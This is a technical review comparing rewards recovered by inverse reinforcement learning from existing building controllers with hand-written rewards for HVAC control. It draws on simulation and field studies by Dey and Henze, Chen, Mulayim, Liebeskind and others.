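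The agent in Dey and colleagues' study has two neural networks, an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates the value of states. They used cloning to train the actor to copy the rules, but started the critic with random values. Dey and Henze report that cloned agents go through a "performance dip", in which they explore in wrong directions before finding something better. They attribute the dip to copying actions without understanding the consequences. The random critic is a likely cause, since its meaningless estimates drive the first updates to a sensible actor. A value function computed from a recovered reward would give the critic a better start.

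Dey and colleagues nevertheless chose cloning because it is simpler. The rules were available in writing, so they generated artificial states covering the whole range of conditions and looked up the action that the rules prescribe for each. This solves the problem of sparse logs for cloning, but not for a method that also needs the dynamics. The rules give an action for a room at 12 degrees in July, but they do not show how the room's temperature would respond.

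According to the 2023 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, the recovered reward enabled the agent to perform similarly to or better than the rules before it interacted with the building. The agent can outperform the rules because a simple reward cannot reproduce every quirk of a rule-based controller, such as a fixed start at five in the morning whatever the weather, and re-optimising can remove a quirk that wasted energy. If the reward explained the rules perfectly, no policy could score higher on it than the rules themselves.

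In a later qualitative assessment, Dey and Henze compare several ways of starting an agent. Some of these methods use a surrogate, which is an approximate model of the building fitted to data.

| Starting point | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | Nothing | Months or years of training, with discomfort and possible damage |
| Cloned rules | The rules, or logs | Faster than no preparation, despite the dip |
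| Offline training on logs | Logs with a reward for each step | Poor policies |
| Offline training in a surrogate | Varied logs and engineering expertise | Often effective, if the surrogate is accurate |
| Recovered reward | About three months of logs | Shorter, more stable training, and better results than standard agents after the same training time |
| Exploration guided by surrogates | Surrogates fitted during operation | Better when the agent stays near the rules, and no dip if it starts from a clone |

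The research left out hardware and software implementation, so these findings do not show how such an agent would perform in occupied rooms. Testing such an agent before deployment is also difficult when logs are sparse. In a simulation with ten policies pre-trained by imitation, *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning* used a fitted model to predict each policy's costs. The average error was 1.84 percent for energy but 14.1 percent for comfort.

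### Why demand limits were hard to recover

Dey and Henze's agents had to balance energy use, discomfort and demand costs, which are charges based on peak power. The recovered reward handled penalties for exceeding a power limit poorly. Dey and Henze attribute this to inaccurate dynamics, because three months of data from rule-based control captured too little of how the building responds. As a result, the method recovered only part of what the rules were meant to achieve.

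The power-limit term would fail first because so few readings are relevant to it. Three months of hourly data contain about 2,160 readings, and a building might come near its power limit in only ten of them, whereas ordinary discomfort and energy use vary in almost every reading. The analyst has to infer from those ten readings both what the controller does near the limit and what would have happened otherwise. If the rules never cool the building early to avoid an afternoon peak, the log has no examples of early cooling, and the analyst cannot tell whether the controller allowed the peak by design or had no rule for preventing it.

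A surrogate fitted to the same three months of data would have the same gap. Dey and Henze used the same data for both methods to make the comparison fair, and they note that more varied data produce a better surrogate. More months of data recorded under the same rules would help only if they included new conditions.

### Moving from the recovered reward to the real one

If the rules are bad, an agent that starts from their value function has to unlearn it. Dey and Henze handle this with an importance parameter, which moves the agent gradually from the extracted reward to the actual one. In its simplest form the agent's reward would be

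βR_recovered + (1 − β)R_actual

with β falling from one to zero.

Suppose the existing controller in the heated room has a gain of 2, but the owner weights discomfort and effort equally, for which the optimal gain is 0.38. The recovered cost is 10.57x² + u², and the owner's actual cost is x² + u². Halfway through the transition, the combined cost has an optimal gain of 1.39, which seems a reasonable compromise.

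But the compromise depends on the scale of the recovered cost, which a deterministic controller's log does not determine. The cost 1,057x² + 100u² explains the existing controller equally well. With that cost, the gain would still be 1.99 halfway through the transition, and almost all of the change would come in the last few percent. Dey and Henze say the method needs more research to make training more stable. Putting both rewards on a common scale first, for instance by giving heating effort the same weight in each, would remove one source of sudden changes.

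### A recovered reward in a simulated home

He and colleagues (2025) used a much better demonstrator, a predictive controller with a neural network, to compute good decisions for a home from past data. They then gave those decisions to AIRL, the adversarial method, as demonstrations. The resulting policy needs no explicit thermal model of the house. All results are from simulation.

| Controller | Energy cost in August |
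|---|---|
| Optimiser with perfect foresight | $89.68 |
| AIRL, with 15 days of demonstrations | $103.76 |
| Reinforcement learning, hand-written reward | $114.76 |
| Another reinforcement learner, hand-written reward | $129.27 |
| Rule-based control | $153.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | $155.04 |

AIRL's bill was 33 percent lower than the rule's and 16 percent higher than the bill with perfect foresight. This comparison covers only bills, and any controller can reduce its August bill by letting the house get warmer.

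Recovering a reward was not enough to beat the rule, since maximum-entropy IRL did slightly worse than it. AIRL's 10 percent lead over the better conventional learner is hard to attribute to the reward, because AIRL had 15 days of near-optimal decisions to learn from, while a conventional learner has to find good decisions by trial and error. A policy cloned from the same demonstrations would be a more informative comparison, because it would have the same data but no reward.

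The experiment also doesn't remove the need to write an objective, because somebody had to choose the costs in the MPC program that served as the demonstrator. AIRL converted that hand-written objective into a policy that runs without the MPC model, which is useful in a house where nobody wants to maintain one. A building with only a crude rule-based controller has no such demonstrator. A reward recovered perfectly from the rule in the table would only explain the behavior of a controller with a bill of $153.82.

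### Copying the rules in a real office

Imitation without a recovered reward has gone further in practice. Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, cloned a rule-based controller, then let the copy keep learning in a real office. The hand-written reward penalised energy use and, when the office was occupied, the square of how far the temperature was outside the range of 21 to 23 degrees.

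The learning agent used 40 percent less energy than two rule-based controllers, one of which it had copied, and its temperature violations were 43 and 13 percent lower. A proportional-integral controller kept the temperature in the band more reliably but used 45 percent more energy than the agent.

Only the agent ran in the office. The other controllers ran in a digital twin, a computer model of the same room, whose energy figures were off by about 7 percent and temperatures by about half a degree. The model's energy error is too small to explain the energy saving. The 13 percent improvement in comfort is less certain, because half a degree is a quarter of the permitted two-degree band.

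A perfect clone of the original rules would have used as much energy as they did, so the improvement came from online learning, and thus from the hand-written reward. Cloning made it acceptable to start that learning in the office.

### Learning the dynamics instead of the cost

Chen and colleagues' Gnu-RL imitates an existing controller with a planner instead of an ordinary neural network. The planner has a linear model of the building and a quadratic cost. Training uses the technique from *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* to adjust the parameters until the planner reproduces the logged actions and predicts the logged temperatures. The technique could also learn the cost, but in Gnu-RL engineers specify the cost and training learns only the dynamics matrices A, B_u and B_d. B_d describes the effect of disturbances such as weather.

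This reverses inverse optimal control by fixing the cost and fitting dynamics under which the logged behaviour is a good plan. Suppose an engineer sets both weights in the heated room to 1 and fits a and b to the existing controller's log. With an infinite planning horizon, the perfect fit is a = 1.28 and b = 0.29, while the true values are 0.9 and 0.1. In the fitted model, the unheated room's distance from its setpoint grows by 28 percent each step. The fit puts the controller's preference into the dynamics, because a gain of 2 would not be optimal at such a low weight on comfort without this exaggerated drift.

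A simulation of a 600-square-metre office gives some indication that dynamics fitted in this way do more than predict temperatures. Chen and colleagues started one planner by imitation and another by minimising prediction error alone. The second predicted temperatures to within 0.15 degrees but consistently supplied too little heat. During online learning, a version that kept minimising prediction error used 28 percent less heat than Gnu-RL, but left a predicted 18.8 percent of occupants dissatisfied, compared with 9.6 percent for Gnu-RL. Chen and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction does not guarantee good control. Good control also does not show that the fitted physics is right, which matters to anyone who wants to interpret the parameters.

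In the same simulation, Gnu-RL used 6.6 percent less energy than the best published learning agent and kept occupants more comfortable. It used 21 percent less than the office's existing controller, but that controller heated the building day and night. Restricting it to occupied hours saved 18 percent without any learning.

Chen and colleagues let Gnu-RL control the airflow to a real conference room for three weeks in June 2019. The room's cooling demand was 82.8 kWh, 16.7 percent below the weather-adjusted demand under the existing controller in the previous two Junes. The typical gap between temperature and setpoint was 1.02 °F, down from 2.4 and 2.7 °F in those Junes. The agent cooled too much at first and too little in the second week, but by the end it followed the setpoint fairly well.

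Some of the saving probably came from better information. The existing controller treated the room as occupied from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., while Gnu-RL used the booking calendar and an occupancy sensor. Engineers also made two important choices by hand. They set the weight on comfort to 2 when the room was occupied and 0.01 when it was empty. And because the existing controller often missed its setpoint, Chen and colleagues trained only on 20 days when it had performed reasonably well, which was another way of specifying the objective.

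### Cost weights from an occupied house

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) came closer to recovering a reward in an occupied building. They planned to use Gnu-RL in a 1920s house in Indiana, but practical limitations made it unworkable. Their modified version, Ibex-RL, also learns the cost weights.

The house has a heat pump and a less efficient electric backup heater. Ibex-RL plans 24 hours ahead and has nine parameters. Six describe the physics, such as heat loss and solar gain, and three are weights in the cost:

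- squared deviation from the setpoint
- heat-pump power
- backup-heater power

The initial fit used a month of hourly logs from the existing controller. It adjusted all nine parameters together so that the planner's actions and predicted temperatures matched the logs. The three weights are therefore a recovered cost. Multiplying all three by the same factor doesn't change the planner's actions, so only two ratios between them are meaningful.

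These ratios are only as reliable as the physics fitted alongside them. The logs included no deliberate disturbances, and some settings of the fitting program produced models that predicted temperatures well but greatly underestimated the effect of the heating. Mulayim and colleagues chose the settings that best matched the logged actions because they wanted the new controller to begin safely. The controller's temperature predictions had an average error of 0.64 degrees on validation data, compared with 0.41 for the model that engineers had built step by step for an MPC program in the same house.

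The two models differ in how quickly the house responds. The fitted values imply that, with constant heating and weather, 69 percent of a temperature deviation remains after an hour in Ibex-RL's model and 80 percent in the MPC's. In the heated room, changing the assumed share from 90 to 95 percent cut the recovered comfort weight by more than a quarter. Nobody knows the house's true values, so neither model can be used to determine what the weights should have been.

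Once Ibex-RL was running the house, it updated its parameters every midnight. It adjusted the physics parameters using prediction errors, and the cost weights using a hand-written reward based on energy, peak power and discomfort. The weight on comfort rose above its initial value. The weight on heat-pump power quickly fell towards zero, while the weight on backup heat stayed much higher.

Mulayim and colleagues see the last difference as a sign of successful learning, because the hand-written reward does not distinguish between the two heat sources. The log did contain this distinction, since the existing controller had rarely used backup heat. But an accurate model of the house would already favour the heat pump, which delivers more heat for the same electricity, so the high weight on backup heat may partly compensate for errors in the model.

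The rise in the comfort weight, to three dollars per degree-hour in the hand-written reward, is also ambiguous. The household may have valued comfort less than that, or the fit to the logs may have underestimated how much the household valued it. The logs do not show which explanation is right, but the occupants could have said which trade-off they preferred.

Mulayim and colleagues tested Ibex-RL for a month in early 2025 and, from 23 usable days, estimated that it used 22 percent less energy than the existing controller, with a 95 percent range of 14 to 30. The MPC had saved 20 percent in an earlier winter. On a very cold day, Ibex-RL kept the daytime setpoint a degree below the 20 degrees users wanted, and overall it caused somewhat more discomfort than the MPC. When they adjusted the savings for comfort, the MPC did better. The two controllers ran in different winters, and the researchers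 corrected statistically for outdoor temperature.

It still adds substantially to the evidence from homes. Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier residential field trials of reinforcement learning, which lasted 43 days in total. In three, the agents trained in a simulator first, and in the fourth, the agent learned entirely on site.

During the month, some of Ibex-RL's physical parameters became unrealistic. The solar coefficient turned negative, which would mean that sunshine cools the house. Mulayim and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the lack of deliberate disturbances and partly to the controller's indirect control of the equipment. The controller calculated a power level but could only send a temperature setpoint to the thermostat, which used a different sensor. The recorded actions therefore did not exactly match the ones the planner had chosen. Interpreting the weights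 would require a log of the heat pump's actual power draw, although a controller that only has to save energy can apparently work without one.

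## Recovered rewards compared with rewards written by hand

Most learning agents for buildings optimise a reward that an engineer wrote. Recovering a reward from the existing controller requires logs, a building model and several assumptions, so it is worth doing only where a hand-written reward takes a lot of work to produce or works badly.

### How engineers write a building reward

The usual procedure has five steps:

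1. Choose a measure of energy use and a measure of discomfort.
2. Scale them so that neither swamps the other.
3. Pick a weight for discomfort.
4. Train an agent, usually in a simulator.
5. Look at the resulting energy use and temperatures, and go back to an earlier step if they look wrong.

Writing a reward by hand for building heating and cooling starts with defining comfort, which can be done in several ways. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives the conventional comfort target as 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer, and describes a newer "adaptive" target that rises with the average outdoor temperature. *Simulation Studies on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Control with Human Interaction* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical model of how likely an occupant is to feel cold, comfortable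 or hot at each temperature.

Energy costs are also hard to write into a reward. Mulero Martínez, Arregi Goikolea and colleagues point out in *Designing a generalised reward for Building Energy Management Reinforcement Learning agents* that a reward measured in money depends on one country's prices and needs regular adjustment for inflation. They suggest expressing energy costs as a share of GDP per person, and adding a penalty for on/off cycles because switching wears out equipment.

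Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, publish both their coefficients and the reasoning behind them. Their agent cooled a test office at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. For each 15-minute step between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. it received the reward

−(energy in kWh) − 2.5 × (degrees outside the range 21 to 22.5 °C)

At night, only the energy term counted. The equipment normally used up to 0.25 kWh per step, and Guo and colleagues wanted comfort to count ten times as much as energy, so they weighted comfort violations at 2.5 per degree. A violation of a tenth of a degree therefore carried the same penalty as using 0.25 kWh in a step. When they later added a humidity penalty in simulation, they tried weights from 2 to 10, found little difference, and chose 8 for that building.

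On seven mild days, the agent used 16.8 percent less energy than a rule-based controller, after a correction for outdoor temperature. On a hot day it left the chilled water too warm, and a separate safety program had to intervene after an hour. Guo and colleagues suspect that this happened because the training data and the simulator had gaps and training had not fully converged. The reward already penalised a warm room heavily, so rewriting the reward would probably not have helped.

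Eisuke Togashi's 2025 review, *Reward function design in reinforcement learning for HVAC control*, covered 79 studies. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) report in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* that the review found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) add in *PIRS* that most of the rewards Togashi surveyed suit a single problem and rarely transfer to other building types or climates.

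### How much the weight matters

If designers choose weights by trial, the results could depend mostly on that choice. Liebeskind and colleagues measured this in a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating. At each 15-minute step, their controllers paid a cost of

(energy use ÷ a reference level) + w × (degrees outside the comfort range)

With w = 2, being one degree outside the range counts as much as using energy at twice the reference level. They tried twelve weights from 0.02 to 2 with MPC and two reinforcement learning methods, SAC and DDPG. They also built a version of each algorithm that treats the comfort range as a hard limit. The table gives energy in kWh per square metre and violations in degree-hours, averaged over three two-week tests.

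| Algorithm | Energy, w = 2 | Violations, w = 2 | Energy, hard limit | Violations, hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2.16 | 6.5 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 2.11 | 13.1 | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | 2.13 | 14.3 | 2.76 | 12.7 |

At a weight of 2, the algorithms differ by at most 2 percent in energy use, although SAC and DDPG produce about twice as many violations as MPC. Changing to a hard limit raises energy use by 7 percent for MPC, 33 percent for SAC and 30 percent for DDPG. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the algorithm does.

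This conclusion depends on the weight used in the comparison, because the algorithm does matter once comfort dominates the cost function. No controller could satisfy the hard limit at every step, since a test could start outside the comfort range and the house had no cooling. The "hard" versions therefore used a very large weight. MPC used 1,000, while the learners raised their weight automatically as long as violations continued and always ended at the cap of 100. Liebeskind and colleagues also trained the ordinary versions of SAC and DDPG with a weight of 100. These versions used 35 and 23 percent more energy, respectively, than MPC with its hard limit.

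The choice of learner also mattered in a simulation of eight homes in Morocco. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) trained the learners SAC and PPO with the same reward formula. PPO used 2.4 percent less energy than rule-based control, and SAC used 27.6 percent less. At least one zone was outside the comfort range 15.4 percent of the time with PPO and 37.8 percent with SAC. Liebeskind and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for every weight, with 128 trials each, which may explain why their learners' results were closer together.

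### What an error in a recovered weight would do

In the Brussels house, changing the weight has the largest effect between about 0.05 and 0.4. At the lowest weights, the best plan is not to heat at all, and MPC begins heating between 0.07 and 0.11. If the true weight were 0.12 and an analyst recovered 0.06, the re-optimised MPC would leave the heating off. Above 0.4, the effect is much smaller. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 increases energy use by only 3 to 9 percent, although it reduces violations by a factor of two to seven.

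The same curve affects how precisely an analyst can recover the weight. A good log gives a precise estimate where a small change in weight visibly changes the behaviour. Noise causes the largest errors where the curve is flat, because many weights fit the log about equally well there, but these errors have little effect on energy use in the same house.

Nothing similar protects against errors from false assumptions. In Porcari and colleagues' experiment, a wrong assumption about the horizon reduced one recovered weight to about a twentieth of its true value. In the Brussels house, an error of that size would turn a weight of 0.4 into 0.02, and an MPC that kept the house comfortable at 0.4 would stop heating it.

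The same weight can also have different effects in different algorithms. Liebeskind and colleagues found large differences at weights between 0.02 and 0.16, partly because their MPC planned only 24 hours ahead and ignored later benefits of heating. Anyone who recovers a weight from one kind of controller and optimises another kind with it should at least try half and double that weight as well. In the Moroccan homes, PPO and SAC learned from the same formula, but an inverse method that assumed both policies were optimal would probably assign PPO a higher comfort weight.

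If the existing controller has a hard comfort limit, its log may not determine a weight. Suppose the one-step planner in the heated room minimises u² plus w times the number of degrees by which the next reading falls below a limit set half a degree under the target. Starting one degree below the target, it adds w/20 kW, up to the 4 kW that just meets the limit. Every weight of 80 or more therefore gives the same 4 kW.

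A log of such days therefore shows only that w is at least 80. On a colder day, when the room starts two degrees too cold, a planner with w = 80 still adds 4 kW, while one with w = 800 runs the heater at its full 6 kW. An analyst with data only from mild weather would do better to report the comfort limit and a minimum weight than a single estimate of w.

### Improvements in manual design

Recovered rewards should be compared with the best written ones, and several recent projects try to make writing them less arbitrary. Normalisation addresses the problem that a kilowatt-hour means something different in a house and in an office block. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, provide 6,000 simulated buildings and use one formula for all of them:

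−(mean squared deviation from the target temperature) − w × (energy use ÷ average energy use of a standard controller)

The standard controller runs in the same type of building and climate. With w = 0.5, a step at that controller's average energy use counts as much as a step with every zone 0.71 degrees off target.

The same formula still produced different trade-offs in different buildings. In a medium-sized office, raising w barely changed how closely the agent followed the target temperature. In a small office, high values of w led the agent to switch off the heating and cooling altogether. Taboga and colleagues chose 0.5 because it avoided such policies in every building in their small test set. The scaling also depends on how good the standard controller is. If that controller uses twice as much energy as necessary, each kilowatt-hour counts only half as much in the new agent's reward.

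In PIRS, Zaregarizi and Yavari tried to make the comfort term less arbitrary by using an international standard, ISO 7730. The standard predicts how warm or cold people would feel, on a scale from −3 to 3, based on air temperature, radiant heat, humidity, air speed, clothing and activity. The reward gives energy a weight of 0.6, and comfort and grid impact 0.2 each. They used five simulated homes to compare this reward with an ordinary setpoint penalty that had the same weights, an energy-only reward, and a simple temperature reward. The figures are relative to a rule-based controller, and lower is better.

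| Reward | Cost | Ramping (rapid changes in demand) | Daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint penalty | 1.11 | 1.55 | 0.96 |
| PIRS | 1.15 | 1.78 | 1.06 |
| Energy only | 1.35 | 2.36 | 1.46 |
| Simple temperature term | 1.40 | 2.47 | 1.49 |

Zaregarizi and Yavari attribute the gap between PIRS and the energy-only and simple temperature rewards to PIRS's basis in physics. But the energy-only reward gives grid impact no weight, and the simple temperature reward gives it half as much weight as PIRS does. The setpoint penalty, which uses the same weights as PIRS but no physics, did slightly better than PIRS. The simulator also did not provide indoor temperatures, so PIRS calculated comfort from outdoor temperatures, which no agent can change. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a comfort standard improves control. A clearer advantage of using a standard is that an owner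 can look up what the comfort term means.

Language models can also draft the reward. In *OccuReward*, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older and fairly small model, to write a reward for five simulated homes and revise it twice. In the first two rounds they gave the model only energy results, and the estimated satisfaction of elderly women was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the third round they also gave it satisfaction scores for four groups of occupants, and the figure rose to 0.80. Energy costs fell by 3.2 percent but remained above those of the rule-based controller.

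The model improved this group's comfort only after someone had measured it, just as an inverse method can recover only concerns that a feature measures. The size of the improvement is uncertain because OccuReward used the same simulated homes as PIRS, and its satisfaction scores require the indoor temperature, which the simulator does not provide according to PIRS. The paper also mentions a known problem in which a generated reward's score improves while actual energy performance gets worse.

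The designer can also let the weight vary. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues make the balance between comfort and energy depend on the outdoor temperature. Alternatively, the designer can specify a comfort limit instead of a weight. In the Brussels results, a strict limit used more energy, and the algorithm still needed a large weight internally. Liebeskind and colleagues mention a looser version, in which the designer allows a total number of degree-hours outside the comfort range and the algorithm finds a weight that keeps within that total. Most owners could judge an allowance of ten degree-hours a fortnight more easily than a weight of 0.3.

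### A point-by-point comparison

| | Written reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Choosing terms, scales and weights, then retraining after each change | Choosing features, limits and a horizon, modelling the building, then checking the result |
| Data | None to write it, but a simulator or many trial runs to test it | Logs, plus known dynamics or experiments to learn them |
| Legibility | High, since someone chose each term for a reason | High with a few separate features, low with cross terms or a neural network |
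| Transfer | The designer has to rescale it for each building | Reliable only if the recovered cost does not depend on the old building's dynamics |
| Inherited faults | The designer's omissions | The existing controller's faults and the analyst's omissions |
| Improving on the existing controller | Possible, because the reward does not depend on it | Possible where the recovered cost leaves out the controller's quirks |

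The best argument for writing the reward by hand is that an engineer can base it on what the owner wants now. If the old controller heated an empty building every night, the engineer can give comfort no weight at night. An inverse method would have to treat the night heating as either a preference or a mistake, and the log does not show which it was. A written reward is also easier to correct, because someone who disagrees with the 2.5 in Guo and colleagues' formula can read the reason for it and change it.

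Recovering the reward works better than writing it by hand when nobody can state the trade-off. An operator who has spent years adjusting an MPC program after complaints may know which settings work but not how much weight to give a degree of discomfort. The log contains the results of those adjustments. The method can also recover priorities that a designer might forget, such as avoiding backup heat in the Indiana house. An agent that starts from a recovered value function also behaves sensibly from the first day, whereas a written reward provides no starting policy.

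Both arguments depend on whether the existing controller's behaviour is evidence of what the owner wants. It is reasonable evidence if someone has carefully tuned the controller in response to the occupants, but hardly any if the controller is a thermostat that still has its factory settings.

A recovered weight may add little when the old controller is poor, as in the Brussels house. The house's standard proportional-integral controller used 2.50 kWh per square metre and left 59 degree-hours of violations. MPC with a weight of 2 did better on both measures, so no positive weights on these two terms could make the old controller optimal for a planner with the same forecasts. An inverse method could still return a best-fitting weight, and MPC using that weight might well improve on the old controller. But the improvement would come from planning with forecasts rather than from the recovered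 weight, because MPC did better on both measures with every tested weight from 0.375 to 2.

It is hard to say which approach takes less work. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers and recommend that future field studies pay attention to costs and labour. In one case with rewards written by hand, Liebeskind and colleagues needed about 11 minutes of computing time to train SAC once on a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, training it five times at each of twelve weights would take about 11 hours, not counting the search for good settings.

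But each training run covered 34 simulated years, so this kind of trial and error is possible only in a simulator. Most inverse methods also need a model of the building. If none exists, creating one may take longer than writing or recovering the reward, and then the choice between them makes little difference to the total labour.

### Few direct tests

He and colleagues came closest to a direct test in a building. In their simulated home, AIRL beat agents whose rewards were written by hand, but AIRL also had near-optimal decisions to learn from. Dey and Henze compared recovered rewards with standard agents only qualitatively.

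Studies in other control fields often start from a policy trained on a known reward, so they can check the recovered reward against the written one. *IQ-Learn* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.99 between recovered and original total rewards on a simulated hopping robot, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for two earlier methods. A high correlation does not guarantee good control after re-optimisation, especially if the system has changed, as it had for Fu and colleagues' four-legged robot. These experiments measure how much is lost in recovering the reward, but they can't show that a recovered reward is better than a written one, because the written reward defines success.

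*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) compares inverse methods with each other and reports that its recovered rewards gave the best or nearly the best final performance in most of its maze and robot-kitchen tasks. In *A Novel PID Design Method via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2026), Jesawada, Yerudkar and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning to turn demonstrations into PID settings, replacing manual tuning and hand-written costs. They tested the method in simulations and on real mobile robots, where it withstood disturbances and noise.

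A fair test for a building would train the same algorithm in the same simulator, once with a recovered reward and once with a reward written by hand. The engineer who writes the reward should have the same logs that the inverse method uses. The test should score both policies on bills and degree-hours, which neither reward defines by itself, and record the hours of work each required. It should also include a clone of the existing controller that continues learning from the handwritten reward, since that combination has already worked in a real office.

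### Using both

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to recover a weight and then tune it by hand. An engineer could start from the recovered value and try a few weights on either side, instead of searching from 0.02 to 2. Controller matching similarly gives an MPC program its first set of weights. In the Indiana house, Ibex-RL automated the tuning.

An engineer can also write the known parts of the reward by hand and recover only the rest. Power limits are on the equipment's nameplate and electricity prices are in the contract, so there is no reason to infer them from behaviour, and fewer weights remain to be found. An engineer who writes the reward by hand can still use the log to set an initial discomfort allowance, which the owner can then tighten.

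Operators can provide information missing from the log. The controller's always choosing schedule B showed only that a unit of energy counts for between one and two units of discomfort. If the operator would accept 1.5 extra units of discomfort to save one unit of energy, the ratio must be at least 1.5, which halves the range. Operators can also explain rules that look like preferences, such as an early start that an installer set for a boiler the building no longer has.

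Inverse reward design combines the two approaches by treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that designers write a reward with certain situations in mind and make sure that it works in those. The method therefore uses the written reward and the environment in which the designer developed it to infer which true objectives are plausible. It plans cautiously in new situations, where those objectives may conflict. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes this as using the written reward the way inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations.

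Suppose an engineer develops a heating cost function in a mild climate, where the electric backup heater never runs, and leaves backup power out of it. In a colder town, an agent that took this function literally would put no penalty on backup heat. Inverse reward design would consider several weights for backup power, say 0, 1 and 3 per kWh, because all of them fit what the engineer saw. On a cold evening, the agent can either use 2 kWh of backup heat or accept discomfort with a penalty of 1. The penalty for backup heat is 0, 2 or 6, depending on the weight, so a cautious agent leaves the backup heater off.

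Experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this approach can reduce harmful side effects of badly specified rewards. But it does not identify the right weight, and in this example the agent's caution leaves the occupants cold. For an existing MPC program, an engineer could use the weights in its design file, the conditions used to tune them, and the log of its behavior since then. If none of these covers a cold evening with the backup heater available, the engineer still has to ask the occupants whether they would pay for the extra heat.
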